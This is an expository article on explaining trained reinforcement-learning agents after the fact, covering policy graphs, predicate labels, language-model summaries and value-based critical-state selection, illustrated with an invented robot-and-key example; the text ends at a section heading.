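# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents after the fact: describing behaviour, finding the moments that matter, and inferring causes

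## What a recorded run shows and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and it receives a number (the reward). Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II and to control robots, and they also use it to tune language models. Most of these agents now choose their actions with deep neural networks, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading a network's weights about why the agent acts as it does.

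The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make these agents understandable. Some researchers build agents whose decision rule is readable from the outset, such as a small decision tree. Others produce post-hoc explanations, which describe how a finished agent behaves without changing it, usually by working from recordings. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the recent interest to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project began with models that make single predictions and later included agents that act over time.

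The need to explain an agent's behaviour is clearest after a failure. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) begins with robotaxis that learned to brake too hard near cyclists, which raised the risk of rear-end collisions, and warehouse robots that collided and started a large fire. Observers had seen such robots "play chicken", driving at each other at speed and swerving at the last moment. An engineer investigating such a case has logs, but what she can conclude about causes depends on what else she has.

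### A robot, a key and a bridge

An invented example introduces the vocabulary. A robot makes three choices on its way out of a building. First, it takes a key or skips it. Then it walks along the left or right side of a corridor, which has no effect on what follows. Finally, on a narrow bridge, it goes straight or steps to the left or right, and stepping off ends the run with a reward of −10. Beyond the bridge, the robot opens a door and receives +10 if it has the key; otherwise, it leaves by a side exit and receives +4.

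| Key | On the bridge | How the run ends | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Straight | Through the door | +10 |
| Skip | Straight | By the side exit | +4 |
| Take or skip | Left or right | Off the bridge | −10 |

Someone has recorded one run: skip, left, straight, and a total reward of 4. Which of the three moments explains the 4?

A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing what happened earlier wouldn't help predict what happens next. On the bridge, the robot's state consists of its position and whether it has the key. It doesn't include which side of the corridor the robot took, because nothing later depends on that. An *action* is one of the agent's options in a state. The robot has two beside the key, two in the corridor and three on the bridge. The *reward* is the number the environment returns after each action, here zero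 until the run ends. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state from a given state and action make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model. Real agents often see only part of the state through their sensors. The log then holds these partial observations, so it may be missing something the outcome depended on.

The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one samples from its probabilities. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, actions and any logged rewards, and an *episode* is one complete run. The robot has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible episodes but only three possible outcomes.

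The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Many methods discount it, which means that they count later rewards for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first action, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 after the third action adds 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 to the return. The robot example has no discounting (γ = 1), so its return is the plain sum of the rewards.

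Another common quantity is the *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a). It is the return to expect if the agent takes that action there and follows its policy from then on. On the bridge without the key, going straight has a Q-value of 4, and stepping to either side has a Q-value of −10. Beside the key, the Q-values depend on what the robot does later. If its policy always goes straight on the bridge, taking the key has a Q-value of 10 and skipping it has a Q-value of 4. Now suppose the robot still crosses safely without the key, but is clumsy when carrying it and goes straight only half the time. The Q-value of taking the key falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, so skipping it is better. Taking the key is the better choice only if the robot goes straight more than 70% of the time while carrying it.

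Someone who has only the log of the recorded run cannot tell which robot this is and would not know that the door exists. The run contains no state in which the robot has the key, so it gives no evidence of how the policy behaves in those states. It also doesn't show whether the robot skips the key every time or one time in ten, or whether it walks on the left by habit or by chance.

### Three questions about a run

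People who want an explanation of an agent may want to know what it does, which moments mattered, or why something happened. It helps to keep these three questions separate.

To ask what an agent does is to ask about its policy, or about a pattern in its behaviour over many episodes. The usual answer is a policy summary, a small set of clips, states or sentences that conveys how the agent behaves in general. Some patterns can't be found by examining single decisions. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender with millions of songs that works well, except that it answers 10% of all queries with *The Final Countdown*. The song is an acceptable choice each time, so the fault is visible only across many queries. They therefore propose defining a behaviour as a number computed from the policy, which is larger the more strongly the policy shows the pattern. For the robot, one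 such number would be the probability that it takes the key when it stands beside it. A single recording of the robot skipping the key is very little evidence about that probability.

Finding the moments that mattered means ranking the steps within a particular run or set of runs. Researchers often call a state critical when the choice of action matters much more there than usual, but they measure this in different ways. Some use the value gap, which measures how much the Q-values of the available actions differ. Others look for the steps that best predict the return, or replace the agent's action at one step and see whether the return changes. A step can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

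As Rachum and colleagues point out, drawing on work in philosophy and social psychology, people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. Someone who asks why his barn caught fire will accept a lit cigarette in the hay as an answer, because the neighbouring barns had no cigarette in them and did not burn. He will not accept oxygen, which all the barns had. A different comparison would call for a different cause. An owner who had hoped for 10 and an owner who had feared −10 can both look at the robot's log and ask "why 4?", but the first wants to know why it was 4 rather than 10, and the second why it was 4 rather than −10.

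Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of the three questions for an answer to another. Milani and colleagues warn that users may infer causation from an explanation that contains only a correlation. They also caution against rationalisations, such as fluent sentences modelled on how people justify their own moves, which can be plausible without being valid. Such sentences may raise a person's trust in the agent while having no connection to how it decides. They lack fidelity, the match between an explanation and what drives the agent's behaviour or its return.

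Surveys divide the field along other lines, and no two agree. Milani and colleagues sort 49 representative papers by whether they explain the features of a state that led to a single action, the training experiences and elements of the task that shaped the agent, or the agent's long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups explanations by whether they concern the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods that identify input features, critical steps in a trajectory, influential training data, or the structure of the policy itself, and *SPOTting the Future* (2026) adopts this division. Saulières (2026) covers the most papers, more than 250, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same main title as the earlier survey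 by Milani and colleagues. He classifies each paper by what it explains and how, and counts 176 that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions.

That last number is strikingly low, since a log contains exactly this kind of sequence of interactions. Rachum and colleagues, who merged three earlier classifications, found a similar imbalance, with 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions and 11 on trajectories. Saulières suspects that the field inherited its priorities from research on classifiers (models that assign a label to an input), where researchers can explain a single prediction or the whole model, but there is no run to explain. He also found that of the 238 papers squarely within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 (not necessarily the same ones) include a study with users. There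 is therefore fairly little evidence for claims that one method explains better than another.

### What the explainer has to work with

How much an explanation can establish depends heavily on what the investigator has access to. With only recordings, which is the minimum, an investigator who has many logged episodes can count how often the robot takes the key, describe its habits, and fit a statistical model that predicts the return from the steps. Cheng and colleagues divide the methods for finding critical steps into those that use previously collected trajectories and those that need to interact with the environment. They note that the first group depends strongly on the quality of the trajectories and has difficulty with states missing from them. If the robot never picked up the key in the logs, statistical analysis of those logs can't show how picking it up affects the return.

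The next level is being able to query the policy by giving it a state and reading off its action, or the probabilities of all the actions. This easily fills some of the gaps in the log. For example, one can give the robot's policy a state in which the robot stands on the bridge with the key, and see whether it would go straight. The answer shows only what the policy would choose, not what the environment would do next. The policy will also output an action for an impossible or very unusual state, and that action may mean nothing.

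Some agents also estimate how good each available action is. A deep Q-network takes in a state and outputs such an estimate, called a Q-value, for every action, so an explainer can read the Q-values from its output. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another very common algorithm, learn their policy directly and usually estimate only one value per state, the average return expected from there. An explainer who wants Q-values for such an agent has to estimate them separately.

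Value estimates are a convenient source, but they are products of training and can be wrong. Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, adjusts its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the agent's new result (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′) and its previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.1 and the robot's estimate for going straight without the key starts at 0, one run that ends in a reward of 4 raises the estimate to 0.4, and it takes many more runs to come close to 4. The agent makes few corrections to its estimates for actions it has rarely tried. A robot that stopped fetching the key early in training may therefore have a poor estimate of the key's value, and an explanation based on that estimate will repeat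 the error.

A simulator that can be reset to any state gives the explainer the fullest access. The explainer puts the robot back beside the key, forces it to take the key, and lets the policy continue from there. This simulated continuation is called a *rollout*, and the average return over many rollouts measures a Q-value directly, without relying on the agent's own estimate. This is routine for video games. In healthcare, driving or industrial control, interacting with the real environment is expensive or dangerous, as Cheng and colleagues note, and a simulator of a hospital is itself a model that may be wrong.

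Explanation methods often need several kinds of information about an agent. Saulières, for example, describes a technique that draws an agent's behaviour as a graph and requires the policy, a value function and a set of recorded interactions.

Agents built on large language models work through a series of observations, reasoning steps and calls to outside tools, and the whole series may be recorded in plain text. Such a log is far more readable than a sequence of joint angles, but it usually lacks Q-values, and a reset can mean restoring files, databases and websites to their earlier condition. *From Features to Actions* (2026) formally distinguishes explaining a single prediction, commonly by scoring the parts of the input, from explaining a task that an agent carries out over many steps. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), most existing methods were designed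 for single predictions and are increasingly inadequate for agents that use tools.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Researchers use the *structural causal model* to state exactly what a log can establish about causes. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by four parts: the variables of interest, background variables that stand for chance and other outside influences, an equation that gives each variable of interest as a function of its direct causes and its background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph.

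For the robot, let K be the choice about the key, C the side of the corridor, B the step on the bridge and G the return. Each U is the chance element in a choice:

- K = f₁(U₁)
- C = f₂(K, U₂)
- B = f₃(K, U₃)
- G = −10 if B is a step to the side; otherwise 10 if K is "take", and 4 if K is "skip"

The equations for K, C and B are the robot's policy, and the equation for G is the building. C appears on the right-hand side of none of them, which is the formal way of stating that the corridor changes nothing. K appears in the equation for B because a robot that sees the key in its gripper may walk differently. (Action influence models, a family of explanations built on this idea, are structural causal models with the agent's actions written in.)

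A model of this kind supports three types of question, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls seeing, doing and imagining, or more technically association, intervention and counterfactual. *Association* concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. *Intervention* concerns what follows if somebody forces a variable to a chosen value, such as whether my car will avoid an accident if I brake hard. A *counterfactual* concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the hard braking that prevented the accident. Bareinboim and colleagues place explanation in this last class.

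Logs alone show only associations, which can be badly misleading. Suppose two versions of the robot produced equal numbers of recordings, and nobody noted which version produced which. One version takes the key, walks on the left and goes straight, for a return of 10. The other skips the key, walks on the right and goes straight, for a return of 4. In the pooled logs, episodes on the left average 10 and those on the right average 4, so the side of the corridor predicts the return perfectly. But if we force every robot to walk on the left, and leave the key and the bridge as they were, the average return is 7. It is also 7 if we force them all to walk on the right. The expected return given C = left is therefore 10, but given do(C = left) it is 7, where "do" means that someone has set the value.

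The problem arises because the robot's version affects both the side and the return but is missing from the log. Statisticians call such a variable an unobserved confounder. Deng and colleagues use sailors and scurvy to make the same distinction, between the health of the sailors who happened to eat fruit and the health of all sailors if everyone had to eat it. Recordings can sometimes yield the second quantity too, but only with added assumptions about what causes what.

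Interventions and counterfactuals can give different answers when chance affects the outcome. In the robot's building as described, nothing after the choices is random. Suppose we add a gust of wind that blows the robot off the bridge in one run out of five, even when it goes straight. Assume that the gust has nothing to do with the key and that the robot would go straight with or without the key. If we intervene and make the robot take the key, the expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The counterfactual is the return the robot would have received in the recorded run if it had taken the key. The robot got across in that run, so there was no gust, and in the same calm air it would have received 10 with the key.

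The calculation for the recorded run has three steps: inferring from the record what the chance events must have been, replacing the equation for the choice in question with the alternative value, and working out the rest of the run with the same chance events. Only the second step concerns the agent's action. The other two require the equations, including those for parts of the building that the robot never reached. Deng and colleagues observe that collecting counterfactual data is generally impossible in reality, because the run has already happened. A simulator partly avoids this problem if it stores the random numbers behind each gust and can replay them after a different choice. For a log from a real building, somebody has to supply the equations, and how accurate the 10 is depends on them.

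## Describing behaviour as graphs, rules and text

A hundred recordings of the robot contain three hundred decisions, too many to read one by one. A policy summary condenses them into a shorter form, such as a diagram of where the robot goes and what it does there, a short rule, or a paragraph of prose. The reader can learn different things about the robot depending on which details the summary leaves out.

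### From recordings to a graph

Real logs rarely contain exactly the same state twice. If the log gives the robot's position to the nearest centimetre, for example, a diagram with one dot per state would have almost as many dots as the log has entries. Methods that draw a policy as a graph therefore first group similar states into what researchers call abstract states. For the robot, five groups would be enough: beside the key, in the corridor with or without the key, and on the bridge with or without the key.

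For each group, the method then calculates what share of the recorded steps that begin there lead to each of the other groups. If the robot skips the key in 90 of 100 runs, an arrow marked 0.9 goes from "beside the key" to "corridor without the key", and an arrow marked 0.1 goes to "corridor with the key". Next, the groups need names that a person can read. In the finished graph, each group is a node, each arrow is marked with a share, and the agent's action appears beside the node or the arrow.

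The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of reaching each next node depends only on the current node. A reader can look for loops, follow the most common route, or multiply the probabilities along a path to predict several steps ahead. These predictions are correct only if the way the agent reached a node doesn't affect where it goes next. That is true of states by definition, but it may not be true of groups, because two states in the same group can lead to different places. The choice of grouping rule therefore matters, and researchers have tried several.

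### Which states belong together

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, put two states together if the agent takes the same action in both and can expect a similar return from both. Their abstract policy graphs require a deterministic policy, an estimate of each state's value (the expected return from there), and a set of recorded transitions, which may come from training. The algorithm discards every transition in which the current policy would have acted differently, so that habits the agent has since lost don't enter the graph. It sorts the remaining transitions by action. Within each pile, it then looks for yes-or-no features of the state, such as whether the robot has the key, that shift the value:

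I = (average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(share without × share with)

The algorithm finds the pile and feature with the largest absolute value of I, splits that pile on that feature, and repeats until every absolute value of I is below a chosen threshold.

For example, a robot might always go straight on the bridge, where its value is 10 with the key and 4 without. If it has the key in half of the recorded bridge steps, the size of I is 6 × 0.5 = 3. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in their experiments, the algorithm separates the two cases. If the robot has the key in only one bridge step in a hundred, I shrinks to about 0.6 and the algorithm keeps them together, so the graph doesn't show the 6-point difference in value.

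Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task in which an agent makes an item from components, some of which need components of their own. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Using recordings that covered 10% of the states in which the task was unfinished, the method correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time. With 80% coverage, its accuracy was 98.7%. Its predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently right when the task involved no chance. When the agent sometimes lost components at random, the predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. The graphs stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the task grew from 32 states to about a billion. Topin and Veloso did not report whether people could understand the graphs, whose nodes showed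 only an identifying number and an action.

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, aimed at readers with no technical background. CAPS, short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, starts from fewer than 500 recorded steps, each with its state, action and estimated value. It scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The regions that the tree identifies as real are dense clusters of similar steps, and these become the abstract states. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer and larger clusters. By default, CAPS chooses the height that minimises the sum of three terms:

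value error + average entropy of the actions in a cluster + α × number of clusters

The value error compares the average value of the states in each cluster with the value predicted from the clusters that usually follow. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are within a cluster, and it is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. The constant α sets how heavily a graph is penalised for its size. The small sample is convenient but leaves gaps. McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS on five tasks, and in one of them, the standard pole-balancing task Cart Pole, a single episode can last 500 steps.

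CAPS also outlines some nodes in red as critical. It treats a state as critical when the policy's action probabilities have especially low entropy, and marks the tenth of clusters with the lowest entropy. For agents with deterministic policies, it uses the value gap instead. A policy can firmly favour one action even when little depends on the choice, so low entropy doesn't show that a state matters. For example, CAPS could outline the corridor in red for a robot that always walks on the left, although the side it takes changes nothing.

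Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, criticise both approaches. People have no intuitive sense of state values, they argue, and grouping by action makes explanations circular. If a state belongs to a group partly because the agent accelerates left there, membership of the group can't explain why the agent accelerates left. ASAP, an attention-based method, instead groups states by which features the policy relies on. One neural network assigns each state to a group, and a further layer turns that assignment into an attention map *g*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The method then builds a masked version of the state:

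masked state = *g* × actual state + (1 − *g*) × baseline state

A feature with attention 1 keeps its actual value, and a feature with attention 0 takes its value from a baseline state. Bekkemoen and Langseth use the state at the start of an episode as the baseline. Training has three goals: the policy should choose actions with the same probabilities in the masked state as in the actual one, each state should belong clearly to one group, and the attention values should be small.

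ASAP was demonstrated on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to climb the hill on its right. In one group of states, the policy accelerated left based on velocity and ignored position. In another, it also accelerated left but depended less on velocity. The experiments indicated that states in the same group also resembled each other and received similar actions, although the grouping criterion used neither the state descriptions nor the actions.

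However, the attention numbers are relative to the baseline. Masking doesn't change a feature that still has its starting value, so attending to that feature brings no benefit in training. The robot starts with an empty gripper, so ASAP would tend to give the gripper no weight in states where it is still empty, even if the empty gripper keeps the robot steady on the bridge.

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) group states that are close to each other under the policy's movements, regardless of whether the agent acts similarly in them. From each group, or "meta-state", they select a few strategic states, which tend to mark intermediate goals. In a building with several rooms, for instance, the states inside one room might form a meta-state, and the doorway the agent heads for would be a natural strategic state. Each extra strategic state adds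 less to their selection measure than it would have added to a smaller selection, so repeatedly taking the best remaining state works well. They tested the approach on four tasks, including Pong and a simplified Pac-Man, and in a user study, where the results were favourable. Bekkemoen and Langseth place it between explanations of single decisions and explanations of whole policies, because it focuses on one state and those within a fixed distance.

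These rules can give different results for the same pair of states. For the robot that always goes straight, the table shows whether each rule would put "on the bridge with the key" and "on the bridge without the key" in the same node.

| Method | States go together if | With and without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso | The action is the same and the value is similar | Apart, unless one case is rare |
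| CAPS | They lie in the same dense region of states, actions and values | Probably apart, depending on the height of the tree |
| ASAP | The policy relies on the same features | Together, since the key doesn't affect the choice |
| Luss and colleagues | The policy moves easily between them | Probably apart, since neither leads to the other |

ASAP's answer correctly describes how this robot chooses its step. But the shared node leads to the door in some runs and to the side exit in others, and the graph doesn't show why.

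### When a group hides a difference

Merging can also produce false rules. The clumsy robot, for example, always goes straight without the key but only half the time when carrying it. Suppose it takes the key in 50 of 100 runs, and the log records its actions and position but not what is in its gripper. Every method then has to treat the bridge as one place. The log contains 75 steps straight ahead on the bridge and 25 to the side, which suggests the rule "on the bridge, the robot steps off one time in four". This rule is wrong in both situations, because the robot never steps off without the key and does so half the time with it.

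This error also affects predictions made by following the graph's arrows. Of all 100 runs, 25 end off the bridge, 25 at the door and 50 at the side exit, so the graph assigns these probabilities to any robot that reaches the bridge. The expected return from there is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, whether the robot took the key or skipped it. The robot actually averages 0 after taking the key and 4 after skipping it. The graph hides this 4-point difference and includes an impossible route, from skipping the key to leaving through the door. Recording another 100,000 runs would make the 25% estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

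A standard fidelity test does little to reveal this kind of problem. McCalmon and colleagues measure a graph's fidelity as the share of steps at which the agent takes the action the graph predicts. Over about 2,000 steps per task, CAPS matched or beat two earlier kinds of graph, except in one grid task where Topin and Veloso's graphs did better. On the clumsy robot's bridge, a graph that always predicted "straight" would score 75%, and that score would not reveal the missing gripper.

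Even a complete log doesn't always help. The robot might always try to go straight, but the wind might catch the key and blow the robot off the bridge in 30% of the runs in which it carries the key. The value of being on the bridge with the key would then be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, the same as without it. Topin and Veloso's measure would give the key zero importance, so their algorithm would merge a safe crossing with a dangerous one.

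### Answers built from predicates

Some methods describe groups of states in words by using predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "the robot has the key". Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, used predicates to let people question a robot. An operator first specifies the important variables and functions in the robot's program, and the system learns a model of the robot's behaviour from demonstrations. If someone then asks when the robot steps to the side, the system finds the states in which it does so, looks for predicates that describe them, and puts these into a sentence, such as "when I am on the bridge and have the key". It can also report what action the robot takes in a situation the person describes. Hayes and Shah applied the system to hand-written controllers and to ones trained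 by reinforcement learning, and presented it as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults.

Choosing how strictly a predicate must fit a group of states is difficult. According to McCalmon and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's method includes a predicate only if it holds in every state of the group, and it produced no explanation for one of the Cart Pole clusters. CAPS includes a predicate if it holds in more than a set share of the states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the cluster, and otherwise with "or". It always uses "or" for predicates that users have marked as mutually exclusive, such as moving left and moving right.

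This nearly always yields a label, but the label may be vague or wrong. If the robot has the key in half of the states in a bridge cluster, CAPS could label the cluster "on the bridge, with or without the key", which is true but uninformative about the key. If the robot has the key in a tenth of the states and the threshold is above a tenth, the label could be "on the bridge without the key", which is false for those states.

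CAPS clusters states before labelling them, so poor predicates damage only the labels. Saulières describes a 2024 method by Domenech i Vila and colleagues in which the predicates define the nodes. Every node then has a clear meaning from the start, but states stay merged if nobody thought of the predicate that would separate them, as with the missing gripper.

McCalmon and colleagues tested their labelled graphs on people recruited through an online work platform, again using Mountain Car. Participants saw a picture of the car and had to say which node of the graph matched it and what the agent would do next. Comparison groups saw no graph, one of Topin and Veloso's graphs, or a graph from an earlier clustering method by Zahavy and colleagues.

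| Graph shown | Responses | Correct node | Correct next action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives a more striking comparison, 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best method, but those figures come from the 20 participants in each group who took longest. The 3% without a graph is far below the third expected from blind guessing among three actions, presumably because the obvious answer, driving straight at the goal, is wrong. So the graph did correct a misleading intuition. The study can't show whether CAPS groups states better than its rivals, since neither rival graph had text labels. The researchers also revealed the correct node before asking about the action, so answering the second question was largely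 a matter of reading the graph.

Labelled graphs can still be too large. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with teams of agents, whose graphs can have hundreds of nodes, and concludes that people can't understand these graphs. Its method extracts only the most probable path from the start to the completion of all the tasks, which in one example has eight states. The reader therefore sees no failures. For a robot that skips the key and crosses safely in most runs, the most probable path would leave out the door and any falls from the bridge.

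### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn the same recordings into prose without anyone designing a graph. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, developed a system for this called SySLLM. It needs a captioner, a program that translates each observation and each action into words. For their experiments in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, they wrote a rule-based captioner that lists the objects the agent can see and where they are relative to it, and gives actions names such as "move forward". Each entry in the log then holds the described observation, the described action, the reward and the number of the episode. (The transcripts of language-model agents need little such translation.)

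The prompt contains general instructions, a description of the task, the captioned log and the desired form of the answer. An earlier version of *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) reports that simply asking for a description of the agent's behaviour produced generic text, and that asking for recurring patterns, navigation strategies and numerical results improved the summaries. If the log is too long for the model, the system divides it, summarises each part, and then summarises the summaries.

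A language model gives a somewhat different summary each time, so the system requests several (ten in the 2025 version). It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the ten lists, and selects the summary that is fifth closest to the average. The closest summaries tend to be general, and the most distant ones contain details about particular situations. This step doesn't check the summaries against the log, so it cannot remove an error that all ten share.

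Admoni and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on nine agents. Three of them had to unlock a door with a key. One could see a 7 × 7 area and succeeded in 93% of episodes, another could see only 3 × 3 and succeeded in 77%, and the third acted at random and never succeeded. The system's summary described the agent with the 3 × 3 view as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle. The summary for the random agent mentioned that it repeatedly opened and closed doors and picked up keys without using them. These are real patterns over many steps, which would be hard to see in a graph of single transitions.

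### Missing and invented behaviour

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to write their own. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and followed much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then broke every summary into single claims and scored each comparison 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.

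Recall is the share of the experts' claims that also appeared in the model's summary, so low recall means that the summary left out behaviour. It averaged 0.84, ranging from 0.69 for the door-opening agent with the wide view to 0.93 for an agent that gathered resources in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. One expert found only half of their own points in the summary of the wide-view agent. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the experts accepted, including claims they hadn't made themselves. Low precision means that the summary contained invented behaviour. Precision also averaged 0.84, ranging from 0.77 to 0.93.

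Admoni and colleagues regard this as minimal hallucination, which seems generous given that the summaries lost about a sixth of the available marks. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Anyone can see in a recording that an agent walks around walls, but "checking" for them is a claim about how it decides, and the captions contain no evidence for that.

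The experts are an imperfect standard. They saw two minutes of video, while the model received 50 episodes in the grid worlds, so they could hardly confirm or refute a claim about averages. The experts and the model can both miss rare behaviour. Behaviour that occurs in one episode in a hundred has a 61% chance of never appearing in 50 episodes (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). In Crafter, with only five logged episodes per agent, the chance is 95%.

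The researchers also compared the text with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects moments that are important according to the agent's own value estimates. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text. In a second task, participants used either a text or a video summary to pick the matching agent from three short recordings. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, participants with the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not detectably more accurate.

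Some participants' comments suggest a possible reason for the preference. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote that "the summary explains why". But the model was given only captions of what the agent observed and did, the rewards, and a description of the task. Its explanation of a turn is a guess about the policy, perhaps a good one, that nobody tested by changing the agent's observations. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, concedes that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to assess whether it is faithful to the agent's behaviour.

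One response is to make the text testable. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) generate written explanations, then convert them into explicit rules that they can evaluate and improve. Suppose a language model summarises 50 of the robot's runs as "the robot usually skips the key and leaves by the side exit". The first half becomes the rule "when beside the key, skip it", which a program can check against the log. If the robot skipped the key in 45 of the 50 runs, the rule predicts its choice correctly 90% of the time.

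The sentence is then accurate, but it doesn't tell the owner why the robot earned 4 rather than 10, because it doesn't connect the skipped key to the missing 6 points. A more detailed summary might add that the five runs with the key each earned 10. But subtracting 4 from 10 gives the points lost by skipping the key only if the robot would also have crossed safely with the key in the other 45 runs. Perhaps the robot takes the key only on calm days and would have fallen with it on the windy ones. Skipping the key on a windy day would then have earned it 14 points more than taking the key, yet the 50 recordings and the sentence describing them would be the same.

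## Picking moments by the agent's own value estimates

Q-values can be used to estimate how much future reward an agent would lose by a choice such as skipping the key. Many agents compute them anyway, so an explanation method can use them to search a long recording for states where the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward, and show a person only those.

The same idea is useful in teaching. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares it to a driving lesson in which the instructor warns a student about an obstacle without telling her what to do. She learns only that her next choice matters. Researchers have turned this idea into several formulas.

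### Three scores for a state

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = largest Q(s, a) − smallest Q(s, a)

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if

largest Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

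where t is a threshold that the explainer chooses. The mean is what an agent would expect if it picked an action at random, so the difference shows what it would lose by not bothering to choose. Some researchers call a difference of this kind a "lazy gap".

Huang and colleagues also define critical states without Q-values. As in CAPS, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), is low, because the agent then strongly prefers a few actions to the rest. Huang and colleagues count entropy as low when it is below a threshold.

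The three scores below are for the recorded run (skip, left, straight, and a return of 4), assuming this robot skips the key nine times out of ten, walks on the left and right sides of the corridor equally often, and always goes straight on the bridge.

| | Beside the key | Corridor | Bridge without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Take 10, skip 4 | Left 4, right 4 | Straight 4, left −10, right −10 |
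| Largest minus smallest | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Largest minus mean | 3 | 0 | 9.33 |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0 |

All three definitions make the bridge the most critical moment, but the robot did nothing wrong there. It lost its 6 points beside the key. The formulas can't reflect this because they don't include which of the available actions the robot took. The bridge is a good answer to "why 4?" for the owner who had feared −10, but it is the wrong moment to show the owner who had hoped for 10.

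Subtracting the Q-value of the action taken, instead of the smallest Q-value, would give 6, 0 and 0, and so pick out the key. This difference is called regret, and Amir and Amir mention it as a possible improvement. But many agents always take the action with the highest estimate. By its own estimates, such an agent has zero regret in every state, even where it is wrong, so the explainer would need better estimates from another source.

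### From scores to video clips

HIGHLIGHTS turns the scores into a short video. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games for each agent in their experiments. The algorithm computes the importance of each state as it comes up and keeps a list of at most five clips. It adds a clip for each state until the list is full. After that, if the current state is more important than the least important state on the list, it replaces that state's clip with a clip for the current one.

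Each clip contains 40 states: the important one, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. Most viewers would learn very little from a single frame. After adding a clip, the algorithm skips the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap. This procedure uses little memory and can run while the agent is still training, but it can't look ahead. If it selects a state with a gap of 6, it will skip a state with a gap of 14 ten steps later.

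Important states are often alike, which wastes clips. If a robot sometimes carries the key, the gap on the bridge in those runs is 20 (10 for going straight, −10 for stepping off), so all five clips could show the same crossing. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new state's importance only with that of the most similar state in the summary. A new bridge scene can then replace an old one without displacing a scene beside the key. This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

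### Choosing between Pac-Man players

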